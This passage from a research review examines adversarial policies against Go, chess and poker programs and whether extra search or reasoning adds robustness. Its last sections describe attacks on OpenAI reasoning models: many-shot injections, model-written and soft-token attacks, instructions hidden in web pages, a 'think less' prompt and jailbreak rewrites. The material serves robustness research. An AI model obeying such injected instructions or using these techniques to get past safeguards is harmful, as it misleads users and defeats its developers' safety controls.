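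The defences barely changed this rate for the strongest attacks, but they lowered the adversaries' win rates. If the trends continue, the May 2024 network would need about 140,000 visits per move to win half its games against the big-ring adversary, and the victim after nine rounds would need about 18,000 against its final adversary. The undefended 2022 network would need some 160 million. By these estimates, training cut the search KataGo needs to win half its games by a factor of roughly a thousand or more.

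This probably overstates the benefit, because the original adversary trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, while the later ones trained against victims with no more than 2,048. The big-ring adversary was also still improving. A longer attack on the defended networks would presumably raise the amount of search they need.

As with the original adversary, the depth of the traps explains much of the difference between the attacks. The atari adversary's trap closes one move after the victim's mistake, and the gift attack takes only a few moves. The strongest ring attacks set deeper traps, which the network itself has to detect, and so far training has enabled it to do so only for rings similar to those it was trained on.

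### Changing the network

If convolution caused the mistake, a different kind of network might avoid it without special training. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a 16-layer vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points and can relate any patch directly to any other. They kept KataGo's output layers and trained the network entirely on its own self-play games.

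The resulting Go program was strong, though weaker than a convolutional one given the same amount of computing. Its estimated rating was 3974 with 65,536 visits, slightly above the highest human rating on record. A faster but somewhat weaker version, which ran the search in parallel, reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals, losing the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening.

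Without retraining, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer with 512 visits, similar to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After another 409 V100 days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer with 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the parallel version by hand and found this attack the easiest of the later ones to copy.

The transformer's adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, where there is less to analyse. This is some evidence against the explanation that the transformer, with only 16 layers, is too shallow to analyse a large ring. The team also found an 11-by-11 position that the transformer badly misjudged. With 512 visits, it gave White, the losing side, a 79.9% chance of winning on average. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. The transformer judged the original position correctly with 2,048 visits,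 so search could still fix the mistake on a board that small.

The experiment shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional trunk, but the type of network may still matter. A small convolutional program that the team trained in the same way became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust for a given strength. Both programs became more vulnerable to that adversary as they got stronger, which is evidence against the hope that ordinary training will eventually remove the weakness.

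The mixed network from Ju and colleagues gives more reason for optimism, because it lost its ring about a third as often as a purely convolutional one. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the project's first version, presented the design as a defence against adversarial policies. The 2025 version, by Ju and colleagues, has a broader title and emphasises playing strength.

The order of the blocks affects playing strength. In tests on 9-by-9 boards, Ju and colleagues' best design alternated two convolutional blocks with one transformer block and won 60.8% of games against a set of KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% and a pure transformer 39.9%. They suggest that convolution is good at local patterns, which a network needs to recognise before it can interpret the whole board. This fits Tseng and colleagues' finding that a pure transformer learns Go less efficiently.

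However, the adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. KataGo's own defensive training had also reduced the same adversary's wins to almost nothing, but retraining the adversary brought them back to 47%. The games also started with the ring already on the board, so they do not show how often an opponent could get the mixed network to build one. The published margin of error of about three percentage points is too small, because it treats all 720 games as independent although they came from only 24 positions. Mixing the two kinds of block evidently helps with these positions, but the results do not show whether the network would withstand a new attack.

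### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

No known public test has pitted a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network released since May 2024. KataGo introduced a larger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software first.

KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training website, the contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo supplied new networks in March and April 2026. The April network became the highest-rated, and KataGo began using it to generate self-play games. An undated announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks that misread fewer complicated fights, but it does not mention rings. KaTrain, a program for playing against KataGo, now comes with KataGo 1.18.1.

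The website's ratings can't show whether the new networks are vulnerable. They come from about two million games between KataGo networks using several hundred visits per move. The site includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but according to the site, the ratings may still be somewhat inflated because KataGo plays only other versions of itself. None of these networks has learned to build traps around rings, so a network could top the list and still lose to an adversary that has.

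The latest KataGo networks may be somewhat harder to exploit. Judging by the training data totals in their names, they have had about 2.3 times as much training since the ring positions were introduced as the May 2024 network. This comparison assumes that KataGo kept including such positions at a similar rate, which its site does not confirm. The change to transformers might also help, especially if the new networks combine them with convolution. But over twice as much training did not prevent the attack on the December 2023 network, and a transformer trained from scratch was easy to exploit. The current networks are therefore unlikely to be immune, although an attack might take longer and need more compute.

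Ke Jie's claims are undocumented, so they do not supply the missing evidence. A skilled player could do a first test fairly easily by trying the known ring attacks against a current network. If the attacks failed, that would show little, because KataGo has learned to beat familiar attacks before. A proper test would retrain an adversary against the new network, as Tseng and colleagues did for the May 2024 version.

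### Proposed remedies

Defending against a known attack takes little computing, so Tseng and colleagues suggest training on many more attacks. But new attacks are hard to produce. In their nine rounds, training the adversary took 18 times as much computing as training the victim, and most of the new attacks were variations on a single idea.

A faster way to find failures would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which an agent performs badly, without training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of successful examples instead of just the best one. MADRID has no published result in Go. An attacker would still need a way to reach the bad positions it found, but finding them might be enough for a defender, because KataGo can start its self-play games from any legal position. The variety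 could matter as much as the speed, because KataGo's training on one kind of ring has carried over poorly to others.

Another approach replaces ordinary self-play with training against a population of different agents. In policy-space response oracles, for example, each new agent learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. This makes training less likely to settle on agents that are good only against copies of themselves. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a league of agents for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues expect such methods to be more robust than self-play but to need more computing. The population would still have to include an agent that discovers ring attacks, and in the KataGo experiments, finding them took a long search aimed at one fixed victim.

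DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different training method that aims to approximate a Nash equilibrium directly. The method works in Stratego, whose game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go is not an obvious obstacle. But an approximate equilibrium can still have weaknesses, and no published results show that either population training or DeepNash's method protects a Go program from newly trained adversaries.

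All the attacks so far rely on a victim that no longer learns after its release. Tseng and colleagues propose updating the victim while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Their defence training suggests this could be quick, since in the first round the victim's results against the original adversary levelled off after about 14 V100 GPU-days.

Watching for repeated losses and retraining the program in response would work best when attackers can reach the program only through its owner. With an open-source program like KataGo, an attacker can practise on a private copy and reveal nothing until the attack is ready, so the defender would start learning only after the first losses. Tseng and colleagues propose this defense as future work and have not tested it.

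## Whether lookahead protects systems outside Go

KataGo's weakness could come from something specific to Go, from training by self-play, or from any search that relies on a learned judgement. Other games help to separate these explanations because their programs combine the three differently. But apart from Timbers and colleagues' adversaries for poker and some smaller games, researchers have mostly collected positions that a program misjudges, or pairs of judgements that contradict each other, rather than training adversaries. These findings show that errors remain despite search, but not that an opponent could steer a game towards them.

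### Contradictions in chess engines

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether evaluations by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, agree with each other. People can check this even though they can't reliably judge a superhuman engine's individual evaluations. For example, Leela's evaluation of a position should stay about the same after its recommended move is played. The team ran this check on 400,000 positions from master games. Evaluations range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

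| Leela's visits | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (without search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | Below 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

More search clearly helps, but the improvement is gradual. Between 100 and 3,200 visits, each doubling of visits removed about 27% of the differences above 0.05 and about 43% of those above 0.25. Some of the remaining errors are serious. In one position from a master game, Leela with 400 visits estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move had allowed a mating attack.

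A test with the chess engine Stockfish helps separate the effect of search from that of evaluation. Stockfish can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older, hand-written function. Fluri and colleagues let the hand-written version search 4.1 million positions, which made it about as strong as the network version searching 81,000. They then rotated and reflected boards without pawns, which should not change the evaluation. It changed by more than 0.5 on 0.4% of these boards for the hand-written version and on 1.8% for the network version. When the hand-written version searched only 81,000 positions, its figure rose to 6.9%. A lot of search can therefore make up for a cruder evaluation, at least on boards that were not chosen to cause errors.

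An attacker would search for boards that the chess engine Leela evaluates inconsistently. A genetic algorithm imitated this search by repeatedly altering and recombining the boards with the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 visits, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.75 on 0.01% of random boards, but on 0.08% to 0.2% of the boards from three runs of the algorithm. The algorithm could put the pieces anywhere, however, whereas an adversarial policy would have to reach such a position by playing.

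### Chess positions that a long search misjudges

In a chess fortress, one side is far behind in material but the other cannot make progress. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a well-known example in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Locked pawns keep Black's pieces out of play, and White draws by moving the king on the light squares.

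*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions. Even with a million visits, it evaluated only 3.64% correctly. In Penrose's position, the network alone predicted a win for White, and search changed this to a loss. Search probably fails because it can't reach the end of the game. Without a repetition, the draw comes only after each player has made fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. Until then, the search depends on a value head trained on very few positions where a large material advantage doesn't win.

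The network could learn these positions. When AlphaZero started some of its self-play games from them, without being shown the answers, its success rate rose to 96.23%. When the team trained it on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, it judged 88.24% correctly, but this fell to 11.76% when they trained it on one of Penrose's two positions and tested it on the other. Similarly, KataGo's defensive training stopped familiar ring attacks but not rings of a new shape.

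These tests used a reduced version of AlphaZero that trained quickly, so the full version might do better. Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players in one network, rewarding nine of them for placing their pieces differently from the others. With up to 100 million search visits, the team solved two difficult Penrose positions. This modestly supports training a varied population, one of the remedies proposed for Go, but nobody in these tests tried to exploit the team.

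A misjudged fortress is also less useful to an attacker than a misjudged ring. KataGo loses the game when it loses its ring, whereas a chess engine that overrates its chances against a fortress usually just fails to win. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, an opponent that always draws hasn't shown that the engine is exploitable, and would have to make it overreach and lose.

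The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, in 2008. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard and lost. Nakamura devised the plan himself rather than training an adversary to find it, but the game is the closest chess parallel to the human wins against KataGo. Rybka's evaluation was hand-written, which suggests that this kind of failure requires neither self-play nor a neural network. Such wins have become rare as chess engines have improved.

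### Nim, where a partly right judgement is useless

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Whether the player to move is winning depends on the heap sizes written in binary, one below another. If every column has an even number of ones, that player is losing. Otherwise, that player is winning. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5 (001, 011 and 101), every column has an odd number of ones, so the player to move can win. Taking three counters from the heap of 5 leaves 1, 3 and 2, which makes every count even.

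Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. They had expected it to cope with more than 50 heaps, but it played well only with fewer than ten. On larger boards, its policy head found good moves and its value head predicted the winner no better than chance. Zhou and Riis attribute this to neural networks' difficulty in learning whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones. In Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, if even one heap is hidden, the others may give no indication of who is winning.

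Search can't help much in that case, because averaging thousands of random guesses produces no information. It works only near the end of the game, where the program can examine every continuation. This is a failure of training rather than an attack. An opponent that follows the binary rule would beat the program, but it would also beat everyone else from a winning position, so the results would be transitive. Still, Nim shows that search with a learned judgement can fail in a game without anything like Go's rings.

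Zhou and Riis also describe a chess position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela had not found the mate after a million visits, although conventional engines find such mates almost instantly. The policy head gave the correct first move a prior of 16.5%, so the search must have tried it. Leela more likely missed the mate because a later move had a very low prior, as in the earlier example with several quiet moves.

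They use such cases to distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game toward familiar positions. An expert plays correctly in every position that can arise. Misjudged fortresses and missed mates show only that chess programs are not experts. The ring attack beats KataGo starting from an empty board, so KataGo is not even a champion.

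### Poker and what lookahead can guarantee

The strongest evidence in favour of lookahead comes from poker. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced local best response, a method for exploiting a fixed poker program. It needs to know how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand, which is similar to gray-box access. From the program's bets, it works out the probability of every hand the program might hold, and from these its own chance *p* of winning if nobody bets again. It values a call at

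*p* · pot − (1 − *p*) · cost of calling,

and does a similar calculation for each bet, including the chance that the program folds. It then takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Local best response, a simple opponent that is computed rather than trained, won more than three big blinds per hand against each of four competition poker programs, including two of the top three from 2016. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. Like a trained adversary, local best response wins through legal play tailored to its victim. None of the four programs searched during play. They had solved a simplified version of the game in advance, treating similar hands as the same, and looked up their moves in that solution.

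At every decision, the poker program DeepStack works out a new strategy by looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate what follows (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). It beat a group of 33 professionals by 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand over about 45,000 hands. Local best response could not exploit it, and lost to it by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

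DeepStack's method also comes with a theorem. If the network's estimates are wrong by less than ε, and the program improves its strategy over T rounds of calculation at each decision, then its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂ / √T,

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. More calculation shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. However long DeepStack calculates, the guarantee is only as good as the network. The theorem doesn't apply to KataGo's search, but the ring attack fits the same pattern, with a large error in the network that more search removes only slowly.

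DeepStack's result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The version that played considered only a few bet sizes to save time, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Local best response can also miss weaknesses. In one of Lisý and Bowling's tests, it lost to a program by 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent using the same bet sizes would have beaten that program by 90 thousandths.

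DeepStack also differs from the other programs in its training data. Its network learned from about 11 million randomly generated poker situations rather than from its own games. This may protect it from the kind of gap that self-play left in KataGo, whose training games almost never contained large rings. The comparison suggests that lookahead can work well with a network trained on a wide range of situations, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the lookahead and how much from the training.

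### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search applies the exact rules of the game, so it finds the true result if it searches far enough. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a learned model of the game instead. An error in that model could cause the search to miss the refutation of a bad move even when it examines the right line of play. An adversary would have another component to exploit, which is a reason to expect such planners to be no safer than AlphaZero. This is an inference from their design, not an experimental result.

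Grupen (2023) provides indirect support in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. He found that search masked failures in AlphaZero's policy and value heads, and he changed the training to make the two heads agree more closely. If search using a game's exact rules can hide a network's faults during ordinary play, good results from a planner with a learned model are also weak evidence that its network is sound.

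### Language models that reason for longer

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Like giving KataGo more visits, this increases the computing per answer without changing the network. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, from adversarial attacks. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

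In the main experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, to add 1 to the correct answer, or to multiply it by 7. The team tried three kinds of attack:

- The many-shot attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour.
- Another language model wrote the passage, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure.
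- The soft-token attack used the model's weights to optimise strings of numbers that the model processed in place of words.

For a many-shot attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't do the multiplication the attacker wanted. Longer reasoning also helped the model resist soft tokens in nearly all the tasks, although attacks with enough soft tokens still worked. When the team hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

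The results were less clear for harmful requests. Longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules. But it made little difference against a language model that could rewrite the request and usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful intent, so an answer might count as a success without breaking OpenAI's rules. Their explanation is plausible, but the pattern also resembles Go, where resistance to an old adversary was weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

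Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. Finding one took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, around 16 at the three middle levels, and about 23 at the highest, so the most reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work without stopping them. The team then tried each prompt at the other four levels. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, but only about 20% of the time at each of the top three.

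Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. A "think less" prompt got o1-mini to reason more briefly, which made it easier to mislead, though o1-preview resisted better. KataGo's opponents could not do this, because the experimenters fixed its visits. Very long reasoning was also associated with successful attacks. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have been stuck in unproductive loops, or the attack may already have confused it and made it reason for longer.

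### Later evidence on longer reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only if the attacker cannot see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

For example, if each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. A Go program does not have this problem because only the move it chooses affects the game.

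*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation during reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, simple ways of adding computation greatly improved robustness, but only in models that were already fairly robust. Training on attacked data therefore made the extra computation more useful.

The Go experiments only partly support this. After nine rounds of defensive training, extra search helped the program far more against the two new adversaries than it had helped the undefended KataGo against the original ring attack. But against the final adversary from those rounds, extra search helped no more than it had in that earlier case. Defensive training does not seem to make search more useful against an attacker that has kept adapting to the training.

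### Where the comparison with tree search breaks down

KataGo's search uses an exact simulator, so the legal moves and resulting board positions are correct even when its estimate of who is winning is wrong. A language model reasons with the same network that the attack targets, and may describe the consequences of an action wrongly. Running code or using a separate calculation tool can give an exact answer, but no such check exists for how a person will use a piece of information.

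Most requests to a language model also lack fixed rules and a clear end. In the arithmetic tasks, the model was explicitly told to ignore a passage and only one answer was right, so it had a definite standard to check its reasoning against. When a safety policy is ambiguous, more reasoning may only lead the model to a better argument for the wrong interpretation. The passing attack on KataGo raised a milder version of this problem, because people disagreed about which scoring rules should apply. KataGo's search could still determine the winner under the rules it was given, but a language model can stop reasoning without learning whether its answer was safe.

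The attacks that longer reasoning defeated most completely resemble the passing attack more than the ring attack, because the model could avoid the error by checking one instruction again. An input that distorted every step of the reasoning in the same way would be more like the ring attack, since checking again would repeat the mistake. The attacking language model had at most 25 attempts to find such an input, while the ring adversary played about a million training games.
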